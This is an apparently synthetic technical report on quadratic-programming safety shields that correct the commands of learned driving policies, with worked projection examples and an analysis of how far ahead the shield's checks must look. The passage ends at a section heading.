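# Quadratic-programming safety shields for learned driving policies, and how far ahead they should look

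## What a safety shield does in a self-driving car

A safety shield, also called a safety filter, is software that sits between the part of a self-driving car that picks driving commands and the parts that carry them out. It checks each command before the car executes it, leaves the command unchanged if it keeps the car within its safety limits, and alters it otherwise. The shields in this report check commands from a learned driving policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a description of the traffic situation into a steering and acceleration command. A computer has tuned this rule through practice, rather than a programmer writing it by hand.

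When a driving policy is learned through practice, the method is usually reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setting. An agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible on average. For a car, the action is the driving command and the environment is the road and its traffic, which are nearly always simulated during training. The reward increases with progress along the route and decreases with collisions.

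### One control cycle

One example is a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction whose light has no separate phase for turning cars. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviors, gives this maneuver the highest safety load because the car must find a gap in the oncoming traffic, keep clear of people on the crosswalks and hold a stable arc while obeying the signal and the right of way. In *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021), Guan, Ren and colleagues built a driving system with a shield and simulated it making such a turn in dense traffic at a junction 50 meters square. The details of the example come from their system.

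The car's computer repeats the same cycle every 0.1 seconds. Each cycle starts from the state, a list of 41 numbers that describes the situation at that instant. Six describe the car itself: two for position, two for forward and sideways speed, one for heading and one for how fast the heading is changing. Another 32 give the positions, headings and speeds of eight other vehicles whose routes could cross the car's. The last three give the car's distance from its reference path and how far its heading and speed are from what they should be there.

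The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, turns these numbers into a proposed control, which consists of a front-wheel angle and an acceleration. (A second network has already picked which of three candidate paths through the junction to follow.)

The next component is the prediction model, a set of formulas that give the next state from the current state and a control. For the car itself, Guan and colleagues use a bicycle model, which merges the left and right wheels into one wheel at the front and one at the rear. They use cruder formulas for the other vehicles, assuming that each vehicle keeps its current speed and turns at a rate that suits its lane. That rate is zero for an oncoming car going straight. Running the formulas again on their own output gives the state 0.2 seconds ahead, then 0.3, and so on.

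The shield checks the predicted states against its constraints, which are conditions the car must never break. Each constraint has a safety margin, such as the distance to the oncoming car minus a required gap, and a margin of zero or more counts as safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) defines the safe set as all the states in which every margin is zero or more, with margins for the clearance to the lane boundaries and to every other vehicle. An admissible control is one that respects the car's physical limits and satisfies every constraint the shield imposes at that moment. The shield lets the proposed control through if it is admissible and otherwise replaces it with one that is. The car applies the result for a tenth of a second, then the sensors measure a new state and the cycle repeats.

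Guan and colleagues illustrate an episode in which the car waits at a red light, enters the junction on green and meets several oncoming cars going straight. As it slows to pass behind the first of them, the shield intervenes to prevent a possible collision. The car then speeds up along a different path and clears the junction ahead of the next oncoming car. Each cycle took less than 10 of the 100 milliseconds available.

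The reason to use a learned policy is its speed. A car could instead treat the whole task as an optimization problem (follow the path, keep every gap for the next 2.5 seconds) and solve it again in each cycle. Guan and colleagues did this with a standard solver for comparison. The solver chose the same path and produced similar steering and acceleration, but it took about 1,000 milliseconds, ten times what the cycle allows. Training a policy moves most of that computation to before the drive, so the shield has only a small problem to solve on the road.

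### Why a trained policy is not safe by itself

Guan and colleagues included safety in their policy's training objective by adding a penalty to the tracking error. The penalty applies whenever a predicted margin falls below zero, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. They still conclude, for two reasons, that no policy trained this way can strictly guarantee safety.

One problem is that the constraints should hold in every state the car could be in, and there are infinitely many, but training can only average the penalty over states the simulator produced. With the published settings, training ran 200,000 updates on batches of 1,024 states, or about 205 million draws, many of them repeats. If each of the 41 numbers in the state could take only two values, there would be about 2.2 trillion combinations. This comparison overstates the problem, because most of those combinations would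 never occur in traffic and a network does generalize between neighboring states. But the procedure doesn't rule out a dangerous state that lies between the samples.

The other reason is that a real network has a limited number of units, so it comes out somewhat suboptimal, and in some situations an error can produce an unsafe command. The argument that the trained network matches the ideal policy assumes a network that can represent any function exactly.

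The penalty also doesn't rule out violations, because when its weight is finite, a small violation that improves tracking can still give the best score. In the proof that this training method converges, the weight can grow without limit, but in the runs it started at 1 and rose by a tenth every 10,000 updates, ending at roughly 7.

Harsher penalties for collisions would not fully solve these problems. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent learns to avoid a penalty only by incurring it often enough for the effect to reach its earlier decisions. Xu and colleagues note that even after training, collision penalties make collisions rarer but do not rule them out, and that behavior degrades on road layouts not included in training or in the move from a simulator to a real vehicle. They conclude that the safeguard should not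 depend on how well the policy generalizes.

In 100 simulated runs, the complete system of Guan and colleagues, including its shield, had no collisions, whereas a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for a safe crossing and minus 100 for a crash, had 31. The two systems were also trained differently, so it is unclear how many of the 31 collisions the shield would have prevented. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same policy with and without a filter. The car never hit the road boundary with the filter, but without it the average was between 7.0 and 28.6 hits per run, depending on which of four scenarios it drove. However, the experimenters deliberately used a policy they describe as undertrained, and the obstacles were road edges, which do not move.

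### Three ways to intervene

Once the shield can identify inadmissible controls, it still needs a rule for handling them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the existing methods into masking, replacement and projection.

With masking, the shield works out which actions are safe before the policy chooses, and the policy can pick only from those. This suits problems with few possible actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a small grid with lava tiles, and the shield marks every possible move as safe or unsafe. Steering angles and accelerations are continuous, so a shield can't list them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues devised a continuous version of masking, but it needs the safe controls to form a box with the same center as the full range of controls. In the left turn, that condition fails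 quickly because the safe accelerations lie toward the braking end of the range when a car is approaching.

Replacement and projection both act after the policy has chosen an action. In replacement, the shield discards an unsafe action and substitutes another that has been checked or is safe by design. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) gives a simple example. The software assumes each neighboring vehicle will keep a constant speed, and if a left lane change would put the car in the stretch of road that a neighbor is about to cover, it slows the car instead. The substitute need not resemble the original action, and can be a fixed emergency maneuver or even a safe action picked at random.

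Projection picks the admissible control closest to the proposed one. Suppose that in the left turn the policy proposes to accelerate at 1.5 meters per second squared, but with the steering unchanged, the oncoming car makes any acceleration above −0.5 inadmissible. Projection yields −0.5, which is light braking. Replacement by an emergency stop might yield −6. A mask over the three options "brake at −4", "hold speed" and "accelerate at 1.5" would leave only "brake at −4".

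Projection keeps corrections small, which is why Xu and colleagues choose it. They observe that methods that substitute a backup maneuver can jump from the policy's command straight to full braking. In dense traffic, such a jump endangers drivers behind, and it also discards any sensible part of the policy's command, such as the steering angle.

Projection has more requirements, which Krasowski and colleagues list. It needs a distance function, which for a car means deciding how a degree of steering compares with a unit of acceleration. The safety conditions must take a form that an optimizer can handle in the time available. With linear constraints and squared distance, the task becomes a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. At least one admissible control must exist in every cycle, or the problem has no solution. The shield also needs a conformant prediction model, meaning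 one whose predictions cover everything the real car and traffic might do, including disturbances and modeling errors.

This last demand is strict, and it applies to any shield that promises a hard guarantee, whichever way it intervenes. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model, so the shield cannot protect against a hazard the model omits. The left-turn system of Guan and colleagues forecasts a single future for each oncoming car, at constant speed. That forecast excludes a driver who accelerates to beat the light, so the system does not meet the conformance standard, although it performed well in simulation. Widening the forecast to cover such drivers would make the shield more restrictive. A verified shield must never accept an unsafe control, but it may reject safe ones, and it will reject more of them as the model covers more futures. If the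 forecast is widened far enough, the shield will keep the car waiting at the junction indefinitely.

Krasowski and colleagues would recommend projection mainly to someone who already has the constraints in a suitable mathematical form. They tried all three approaches on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and replacement gave the best average performance. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so they still needed a fallback. They also noticed that projection tends to put the system at the edge of what is allowed, which leaves very little room after a few unsafe proposals in a row.

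The performance ranking may be limited evidence against projection in a car. It comes from policies that learned with the shield switched on, whereas Guan and colleagues added their shield to a finished policy. The main comparison also replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, which few people would want a car to do in the middle of a junction. However, the numerical failures and the shrinking room can occur in any shield that projects, on any road, so a design for a car has to deal with them.

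### Where the driving shield comes from

Driving shields draw on work in control engineering, formal verification and machine learning. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014), Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada used a quadratic program to compute cruise-control commands. A safe following distance (in meters, at least half the speed in kilometers per hour) was a hard constraint, and the driver's chosen speed was a soft goal that yielded to it when the two conflicted. They enforced the distance with a barrier function, which measures the safety margin, and a limit on how fast that margin may shrink. Their controller did not use a learned policy. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They generated shields automatically from a coarse model of the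 environment and rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never run a red light". A shield either gave the learner a list of safe actions or corrected the unsafe actions it chose. To show why a shield must plan ahead, they gave the example of a car that must brake long before it reaches a cliff. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues added a safety layer to a neural-network policy for continuous actions. The layer changed each action as little as possible to satisfy the constraints, using a linear model, learned from recorded data, of how the action would affect them one step later. In 2021, Guan and colleagues applied the smallest-correction idea to driving at intersections and checked the next five predicted states, half a second of driving, instead of only one.

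## Finding the nearest admissible control

When the constraints on a car's controls are linear, projection is a quadratic program with two unknowns, and in the simplest case a one-line formula solves it. Most of the difficulty is in deriving linear constraints, because the car's dynamics and the road's geometry are nonlinear.

### The program

The shield solves:

minimize (u − u0)ᵀW(u − u0)

subject to aᵀu ≥ b and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

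Here u0 is the proposed control, a pair of numbers for acceleration and steering, and u is the control the shield solves for. W is a table of weights, usually with positive numbers w₁ and w₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In that case, the first line is w₁ times the squared change in acceleration plus w₂ times the squared change in steering. The two entries of a are the amounts that one unit of each control adds to the safety margin. The expression aᵀu is the sum of each control times its entry in a, and b is the smallest sum that keeps the car safe. Each additional safety constraint has its own a and b. The last condition keeps each control within the car's physical limits. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) study exactly this program with one safety constraint in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. The road-boundary filter in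 *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* has two safety constraints, one for each edge of the road.

If any control meets all the conditions, the program has exactly one solution. With acceleration on one axis and steering on the other, each linear constraint keeps the controls on one side of a straight line, and the limits keep them inside a rectangle. The remaining controls form a polygon that includes its edges, so at least one point in it must be closest to u0. The polygon is also convex, which means that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Two points therefore cannot tie for closest, because their midpoint would also be in the polygon and would be closer to u0 than either. If no control meets all the conditions, the program is infeasible and the shield needs a fallback.

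### One constraint

Suppose for now that both weights are 1 and that the physical limits don't matter. If aᵀu0 ≥ b, the proposal is admissible and the shield leaves it alone. Otherwise the proposal lies on the wrong side of the line aᵀu = b. The shortest way to a line is at a right angle to it, and a points in that direction, so the answer has the form u0 + λa for some positive number λ. Putting this into aᵀu = b gives λ = (b − aᵀu0)/(aᵀa). One formula covers both cases:

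u = u0 + a·max(0, b − aᵀu0)/(aᵀa).

For example, suppose a car is closing on a parked van, and its constraint (in suitably scaled units) is −acceleration + 2·steering ≥ 1. Braking and steering left both increase the clearance, and a unit of steering does twice as much as a unit of braking. The policy proposes an acceleration of 1 and a steering of 0, so the left side of the constraint is −1, which is 2 short of 1. The constraint's coefficient vector a is (−1, 2), so aᵀa is 5 and the correction is 2/5 of a, or (−0.4, 0.8). The projected control is (0.6, 0.8), so the car steers around the van and still speeds up, but less than the policy proposed.

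### The learned safety layer

An engineer can derive a and b from a model of the vehicle, or a network can learn them from data, as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. For each state, their network outputs a vector g, whose entries are the predicted rise in a cost signal per unit of each control. They trained it by ordinary regression on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, fitting the signal's current value plus gᵀu to its next value.

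Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a library of safe reinforcement learning methods for driving, give the layer's correction for a single cost signal. In the notation used here, it is

u = u0 − g·max(0, gᵀu0 + c − ε)/(gᵀg),

where c is the latest cost and ε is the highest cost allowed. Setting a = −g and b = c − ε turns this into the formula above. The sign flips because a cost has to stay low and a safety margin has to stay high. The learned safety layer is therefore the one-constraint projection with a learned a, and Dalal and colleagues point out that it takes three lines of code.

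The projection is exact only for the constraint the network has learned, which may differ from the real one. Dalal and colleagues used distances to walls as signals, which change smoothly as the agent moves. In the driving tests of Zhang and colleagues, the cost is 1 if the car collides or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. A linear model fits such a jump poorly, and the cost stays at 0 however close the car is to colliding or leaving the road. Zhang and colleagues also train g alongside the policy instead of beforehand, because the mix of situations shifts as the policy changes, and they withhold corrections during a warm-up period while g is still inaccurate.

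### Limits belong inside the program

Clipping a control to the actuator limits after projecting it can make a safe control unsafe. Suppose that steering in the van example cannot exceed 0.5. The projection gives (0.6, 0.8), and clipping the steering changes this to (0.6, 0.5). The left side of the safety constraint is then −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, but it must be at least 1.

When the program includes the steering limit, the steering stops at 0.5 and the acceleration must fall further to meet the constraint. The constraint becomes −acceleration + 1 ≥ 1, so the acceleration can be at most 0, and the answer is (0, 0.5). This is farther from the proposal than (0.6, 0.8), but the car can carry it out.

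Clipping the proposal before solving the program is safer, but as Autenrieb and colleagues note, it can still miss the nearest admissible control. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 3 and no steering, but the car's acceleration is limited to 1 and its steering is unlimited. Clipping first turns the proposal into (1, 0), which projects to (0.6, 0.8) as before. Solving the full program from (3, 0) gives (1, 1). Both controls are admissible, but the second is closer to the original proposal. A policy network whose output can't exceed the limits avoids the discrepancy.

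Actuators also have rate limits. If the steering can change by at most 0.3 in one cycle and starts from 0, the nearest admissible control in the van example is (−0.4, 0.3), so the car now has to brake. Autenrieb and colleagues show that these limits leave the form of the program unchanged. In each cycle, the lower bound on a control is the higher of its physical minimum and the lowest value it can reach from its previous setting. The upper bound is the lower of the two corresponding maximums.

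### Weights and units

With weights, the one-constraint formula becomes

u = u0 + W⁻¹a·max(0, b − aᵀu0)/(aᵀW⁻¹a),

where W⁻¹a is a with each entry divided by its weight. Weights of 4 for acceleration and 1 for steering, with no steering limit, move the answer in the van example from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.88, 0.94). Changing the acceleration now costs four times as much, so steering does more of the work.

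An engineer with no preference between braking and steering still has to set the weights, because otherwise the choice of units sets them. Suppose we record steering in units a tenth the size, so every steering value is ten times larger. The constraint becomes −acceleration + 0.2·steering ≥ 1. With equal weights, the projection of the same proposal is now about (−0.92, 0.38), and 0.38 of the new units is only 0.04 of the old ones. The shield now brakes firmly where it used to steer, even though the physical situation is the same.

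Real controls can differ in scale by much more than a factor of ten. *PCARNN-DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) uses a quadratic program to keep a car inside a permitted area. Its two controls are a steering rate in radians per second and a driving or braking force in newtons. One newton changes the acceleration of a 1,500-kilogram car by less than a thousandth of a meter per second squared, while one radian per second turns the front wheels by 57 degrees in a second. If a program penalized these two changes equally, it would make nearly every correction by steering. One neutral starting point is to divide each control by its full range, so that full braking and full steering count equally.

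The weights also reflect a judgment about how to drive. Yu and Scheidegger consider braking the right response when the car has room to stop or when the space beside it is tight or uncertain, and steering the better one when there is enough clearance to the side. A fixed W can't encode this rule by itself, so the constraints have to cover the rest, for example by ruling out a swerve toward an occupied lane.

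### Several constraints at once

In traffic, the shield usually has several constraints to satisfy. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows that an obvious shortcut can fail in two ways. The shortcut is to find the constraints the proposal breaks and make the smallest correction that brings each of them exactly to its limit.

The correction may break a constraint that the proposal satisfied. In the van example, the proposed steering of 0 is within the steering limit, but the corrected steering of 0.8 exceeds it.

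Bringing every violated constraint exactly to its limit may also give a control that satisfies all the constraints but isn't the nearest one that does. If we replace the steering limit with a rule that acceleration may not exceed 0.9, the proposal (1, 0) breaks both this rule and the van constraint. Bringing both to their limits gives (0.9, 0.95), which is safe, but (0.6, 0.8) is also safe and closer to the proposal. Moving from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.95) would require the acceleration rule to raise the acceleration, and an upper limit can only lower it.

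Goel's test for the shortcut checks for both failures. The corrected control must satisfy every constraint, and the push from each constraint, called its multiplier, must be zero or more. If both conditions hold, the control is the exact projection. If either fails, the shield can try other sets of constraints, testing each the same way. This search is short for a car because it has two controls, and two lines fix a point in two dimensions, so no set needs more than two constraints. With q constraints there are 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 sets to try: the empty set, each constraint alone and each pair. Eight vehicles with one constraint each, plus an upper and a lower limit on both controls, make 12 constraints and 79 sets.

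Goel simulated a point mass steering past two circular obstacles. This method took 0.017 milliseconds per call on average, 39 times faster than a standard solver, and its answers matched the solver's to about seven decimal places. In the slowest calls it was about five times faster, taking 3.8 milliseconds against the solver's 20.

Dalal and colleagues avoided the search by assuming that at most one constraint is at its limit at a time. They compute a multiplier for each constraint separately and apply only the largest. This worked in their simulations, even near corners, because usually only one wall was close. The assumption is poor for a car with a truck ahead and another vehicle alongside, and even the van example violates it once steering has a limit.

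### When the constraints are linear

Whether a and b exist depends on the condition the shield enforces. The classic barrier-function condition applies at the present instant and limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, based on the margin's current size. The margin's rate of change is linear in the control if the vehicle model is control-affine, meaning that the control enters it only through multiplication by state-dependent quantities. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) point out in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* that the filter is then a true quadratic program whatever the shape of the safe set, provided that the control limits are also convex.

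A car is not quite control-affine, since its turning rate depends on the tangent of the steering angle. Hunter and Enyioha (2026), in *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, replace the tangent with the angle itself. This approximation understates the turning rate by under 1% at 5 degrees and by 17% at 40 degrees, their simulated car's steering limit. Steering is the only unknown in their quadratic program, so the admissible angles form an interval, and projecting an inadmissible angle means moving it to the nearer end.

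Hunter and Enyioha's constraint shows how a linear program can miss an obvious maneuver. The safety margin is the distance to the nearest wall, and the steering coefficient is proportional to the sine of the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the nearest point on that wall. When that point is dead ahead, the sine is zero and steering drops out of the constraint, so turning away does not help satisfy it. Hunter and Enyioha accordingly describe their guarantee as local and instantaneous.

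Yu and Scheidegger keep the model control-affine by design. They train a network to correct a standard bicycle model, but it corrects only the term that does not involve the control and the factors that multiply the control. The predictions can therefore become more accurate while the model keeps the control-affine form that the quadratic program relies on.

A computer, however, holds each command for a full cycle. At 15 meters per second, a car travels 1.5 meters in a tenth of a second, and a condition imposed only at the start may not hold over that distance. Constraining the next predicted state instead matches how the computer works, but the program is then usually no longer quadratic, even when the model is control-affine. According to *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the constraints then stay convex only if every safety margin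 is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. The distance to a straight road edge is concave, but the distance to an obstacle is not.

### Choosing a side

Obstacles make the allowed region non-convex. A car is allowed on either side of a circular obstacle, for example, but the midpoint between two allowed positions may lie inside it. Two far-apart controls can therefore be equally close to the proposal, and a solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck on the worse side. Paredes Salazar and colleagues describe a choice between global solvers, which take a long time, and local solvers, which can return a control that violates the constraint.

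The usual solution is to replace the circle with a straight line. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), an obstacle-avoidance controller for driving, does this because its elliptical obstacles are incompatible with a quadratic program. *On the Design of Nonlinear MPC and LPVMPC for Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) draws a tangent to the obstacle when a point of the reference path falls inside it, and requires the car to stay on the outer side of the tangent. For two vehicles covered by circles, *Parallel Optimization with Hard Safety Constraints for Cooperative Planning* (2023) uses the direction from one center to the other.

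Let p be the car's next position, c the center of the obstacle and r the required distance. Let p̄ be the position the car is predicted to reach under some trial control ū, and let n be the unit vector pointing from c toward p̄. The linear constraint is nᵀ(p − c) ≥ r. The left side is the component of p − c along n, which can never exceed the full distance between p and c, so any position that satisfies the constraint is at least r from c.

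Turning this into a constraint on the control also requires a model of how the position responds to the control. Using a matrix J of slopes, we approximate the position as p ≈ p̄ + J(u − ū). Substituting this gives aᵀu ≥ b, with a = Jᵀn and b = r − nᵀ(p̄ − c) + nᵀJū. Replacing the circle with a line can forbid safe positions but never allows unsafe ones. Approximating the car's true response with J can also allow controls that lead to unsafe positions.

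The line also determines which side the car will pass on. Suppose the required distance is 2 meters and the trial control takes the car to a point level with the obstacle's center and 0.1 meters to the left of it. The arrow n then points left, and the constraint requires the car to be at least 2 meters to the left. If the trial point were 0.1 meters to the right, the car would have to be at least 2 meters to the right. A 20-centimeter change in the predicted position can therefore switch the required side, and if a barrier blocks that side, the program may be infeasible even though the other side is clear. The line also excludes many safe positions, such as one 3 meters short of the obstacle in the middle of the lane.

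A shield can allow for several ways around obstacles by solving a separate program for each. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which concerns boats, assigns each obstacle a side, +1 or −1, and solves one program for every combination. Two obstacles need only four programs, but eight would need 256. Paredes Salazar and colleagues use less computation by making a single selection in each cycle. For an obstacle with straight edges, they select the edge that the vehicle is currently farthest beyond and require the vehicle to stay beyond it. They prove that changing edges between cycles does not compromise safety as long as an admissible control exists each time, though the vehicle may lose some freedom of movement until the selection changes.

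*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) leaves the choice of edge to the solver. For each possible conflict with an obstacle, the program has a yes-or-no variable for every edge, and the car has to be beyond the edge marked "yes". A solver can handle this mixed-integer program by comparing the sides, but the time it takes can grow very quickly with the number of yes-or-no variables. The shield also covers disturbances and every movement of other vehicles that the traffic rules permit. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a trained agent had 10 collisions without the shield and none with it, and it reached its goal slightly more often with the shield (1,925 times instead of 1,907). The optimization took 0.043 seconds on average. On a physical half-meter model racing car with a slower processor, it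 took 0.14 seconds, longer than the entire 0.1-second cycle in the left-turn example.

### Correcting the linearization error

A linear model of the car is accurate only near the control where its slopes were computed. The standard remedy is to linearize again:

1. Take the proposed control as the trial control and predict where it leads.
2. Compute the slopes and the lines around that prediction, and solve the quadratic program.
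3. Make the solution the new trial control and repeat, until the answer stops changing or the time runs out.

*Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (Zalev, 2025) plans parking maneuvers by solving a sequence of convex problems like this one, with linear inequalities that keep the car's outline clear of the closest obstacles. A faster variant solves one problem per cycle and starts the next cycle from the result. Using this variant, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) solved a steering filter in 5.95 milliseconds, even though the filter predicts 80 steps ahead, which makes its program much larger. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) speeds up nonlinear filters with an accelerated quadratic-program solver.

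Repetition reduces the error in the car's response, but it normally doesn't change the passing side, because each round starts from the side the previous one chose. It may also stop before it converges. The shield should therefore finish by running the final control through the full nonlinear model, measuring the true distances, and accepting the control only if every margin is zero or more.

Such a check can catch errors from the steering approximation. At an angle of 0.5 radians, the tangent is 0.546, so the car turns 9% faster than the linear model predicts. This error is harmless if the constraint sets a minimum turn away from an obstacle, but if it limits the turn toward one, a control that satisfies the linearized constraint can fail in the full model. The shield then has to linearize again, add a buffer to b or use its fallback.

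An exact check is just as useful at the start. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest testing the proposal against the original nonlinear constraints and simplifying the constraints only if the proposal fails, because the simplified constraints would sometimes reject a safe proposal.

### Solving it in time

General-purpose quadratic-programming solvers such as OSQP refine an approximate answer until its error falls below a tolerance. This is normally fast enough for a car. The standard solver in Goel's test averaged 0.66 milliseconds per call, and its slowest call used only a fifth of a 100-millisecond cycle. Predictability is the greater concern. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note that a solver may miss its deadline or run into numerical errors, and that in aerospace it is hard to certify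 one for every flight condition. Solvers also slow down training, where thousands of simulated cars may need a solution at once.

Mestres and colleagues reduce the number of solver calls. A fixed formula gives the projection as long as the same constraints stay at their limits. In each cycle, their filter tries the formula from the previous cycle, checks whether it still applies, and calls the solver only if it does not.

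For one safety constraint with control limits and diagonal weights, Autenrieb and colleagues avoid a general solver by searching over a single number, λ, instead of over controls. For any λ, each component of the control u starts at its proposed value and shifts by λ times its entry in a divided by its weight, stopping if it reaches its limit. As λ grows from zero, aᵀu never decreases, so the solution is the u at which aᵀu first reaches b.

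In the van example with equal weights and steering limited to 0.5, aᵀu starts at −1 and rises by 5 for each unit of λ. At λ = 0.25, the steering reaches its limit, the acceleration is 0.75, and aᵀu is 0.25. After that, only the acceleration can change, so aᵀu rises by 1 per unit of λ and reaches 1 at λ = 1. The control is then (0, 0.5), the same answer as before.

The slope changes only where a control reaches or leaves a limit. With n controls this happens at most 2n times, so the search takes at most four such steps for a car's two controls, or two if the proposal was within the limits. The method detects an infeasible problem before the search by setting each control to the limit that makes aᵀu largest and checking whether aᵀu reaches b.

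Autenrieb and colleagues tested the method on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 controls. With 32 controls, it typically took 0.054 milliseconds, compared with about 0.52 for two general-purpose solvers. It solved all 1,920 problems that had a solution and correctly identified the other 640 as infeasible. One of the general-purpose solvers failed on seven of the solvable problems, all of them close to infeasible. These few failures matter because a problem is close to infeasible when the car has almost no admissible controls left, which is when a shield failure is most dangerous.

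The method cannot be used directly in dense traffic, where several constraints apply at once. An engineer could merge them into a single constraint, but Mestres and colleagues warn that this may shrink the safe set and still not guarantee a solution. Goel's search remains an option for a car, because with two controls it is short and has a fixed maximum number of steps.

Even an exact method can still be wrong because of rounding. Near a limit, the computed value of aᵀu − b may be slightly positive when the true value is slightly negative. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose a separate check that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on aᵀu − b and accepts the control only if that bound is zero or more. If the check can prove neither that the control is admissible nor that the problem is infeasible, it reports the case as unresolved. The check covers only the stored linear constraint,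 so a car whose constraints come from linearization also needs the nonlinear check.

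## Why a safe next step is not enough

A minimal shield requires only that the next predicted state be safe. But a moving car takes time to slow down, so by the time this check predicts a collision, braking can no longer prevent it. The shield has to look ahead for about as long as the car takes to stop, or use a safety margin that subtracts the stopping distance.

### Driving at an obstacle

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a car that drives straight at a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, in meters, and the speed v, in meters per second. The only control is the acceleration, which can be anything from −10 meters per second squared (full braking) to 0. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds:

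next distance = d − 0.1v

next speed = v + 0.1 × acceleration

The safety margin is d itself, so a negative distance means a crash.

The first equation doesn't include the acceleration. Braking changes the speed, and the speed changes the distance only one step later, so the next distance is the same whether the car brakes fully or not at all. In the shield's quadratic program, the safety constraint therefore has a coefficient of zero on the acceleration. If d is at least 0.1v, every control satisfies the constraint and the shield changes nothing. If d is less than 0.1v, no control can prevent a crash at the next step, so the program is infeasible.

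Acceleration first affects the distance in the second predicted state, where the distance is d − 0.2v − 0.01 × acceleration. Full braking now makes that distance 10 centimeters longer than it would be at constant speed. Yang and colleagues use the standard term for this delay, relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the margin before the control appears. It is two when the margin is distance and the control is acceleration.

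The exact zero is partly due to the crude model, which ignores the change in speed during the step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, by Wang and Althoff, uses a model that includes this change. In that model, full braking shortens the distance traveled in the next tenth of a second by 5 centimeters. A car at 20 meters per second covers 2 meters in that time, so the one-step check still has almost no effect.

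Steering can have a similar problem. *LACART* (2026), a collision-avoidance method for robots, uses a model in which the robot drives forward and turns about its axle. Turning does not move the center of the axle at that instant, so a constraint on the margin measured from there does not include the turning rate. *LACART* instead measures from a point slightly ahead of the axle. That point moves sideways as the robot turns, which brings the turning rate into the constraint. This fix fails when the obstacle is dead ahead, the same case in which steering dropped out of Hunter and Enyioha's racing filter.

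### How much distance each check demands

Suppose the car is doing 20 meters per second, or 72 kilometers per hour. Full braking takes 1 meter per second off its speed in each step, so it covers 2.0 meters in the first step, 1.9 in the second, and so on. After n steps, for n up to 20, it has covered

0.1 × (20n − n(n − 1)/2) meters.

A check on n predicted states passes only if the distance is at least zero in every one. No plan keeps more distance than full braking, so this sum is the smallest starting distance at which the check can pass.

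| Predicted states checked | Time covered | Smallest distance that passes | Speed on reaching the obstacle from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 19 m/s |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 9.0 m | 15 m/s |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 15.5 m | 10 m/s |
| 20 | 2.0 s | 21.0 m | 0 m/s |

Stopping takes 21.0 meters in the model. A real car with these brakes would need 20.0, because it slows continuously, whereas the model keeps the speed constant within each step. Every check that covers less than the full stopping distance accepts some states in which a crash is already unavoidable. With ten predicted states, a car 16 meters from the obstacle passes the check but will hit the obstacle at 10 meters per second even if it brakes fully from that moment.

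These figures assume very good brakes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 meters per second squared, stopping takes 41.0 meters and 40 steps, while the ten-step check still accepts anything beyond 17.75 meters. The range of distances that the check accepts but at which the car cannot stop in time grows from 5.5 meters to more than 23. A braking example in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also shows that whether a car can keep its clearance depends on its speed and braking ability, not on its position alone.

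Now suppose the policy keeps proposing to hold 20 meters per second. The car has to start braking at 21 meters, but a shield with a one-step check approves the proposal at 21 meters, then at 19, 17 and so on down to 3. At 1 meter, no control passes the check. By then, the shield has approved nine controls in a row from states in which the crash was already certain.

A five-step check intervenes earlier, but not early enough. When the car is 11 meters away, the check still lets it hold its speed. At 9 meters, only full braking passes the check, so the shield applies it. One cycle later, the car is 7 meters away and moving at 19 meters per second. Five more steps of full braking would cover 8.5 meters, so the program is now infeasible, even though the shield braked as the previous program required.

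### Passing once and passing forever

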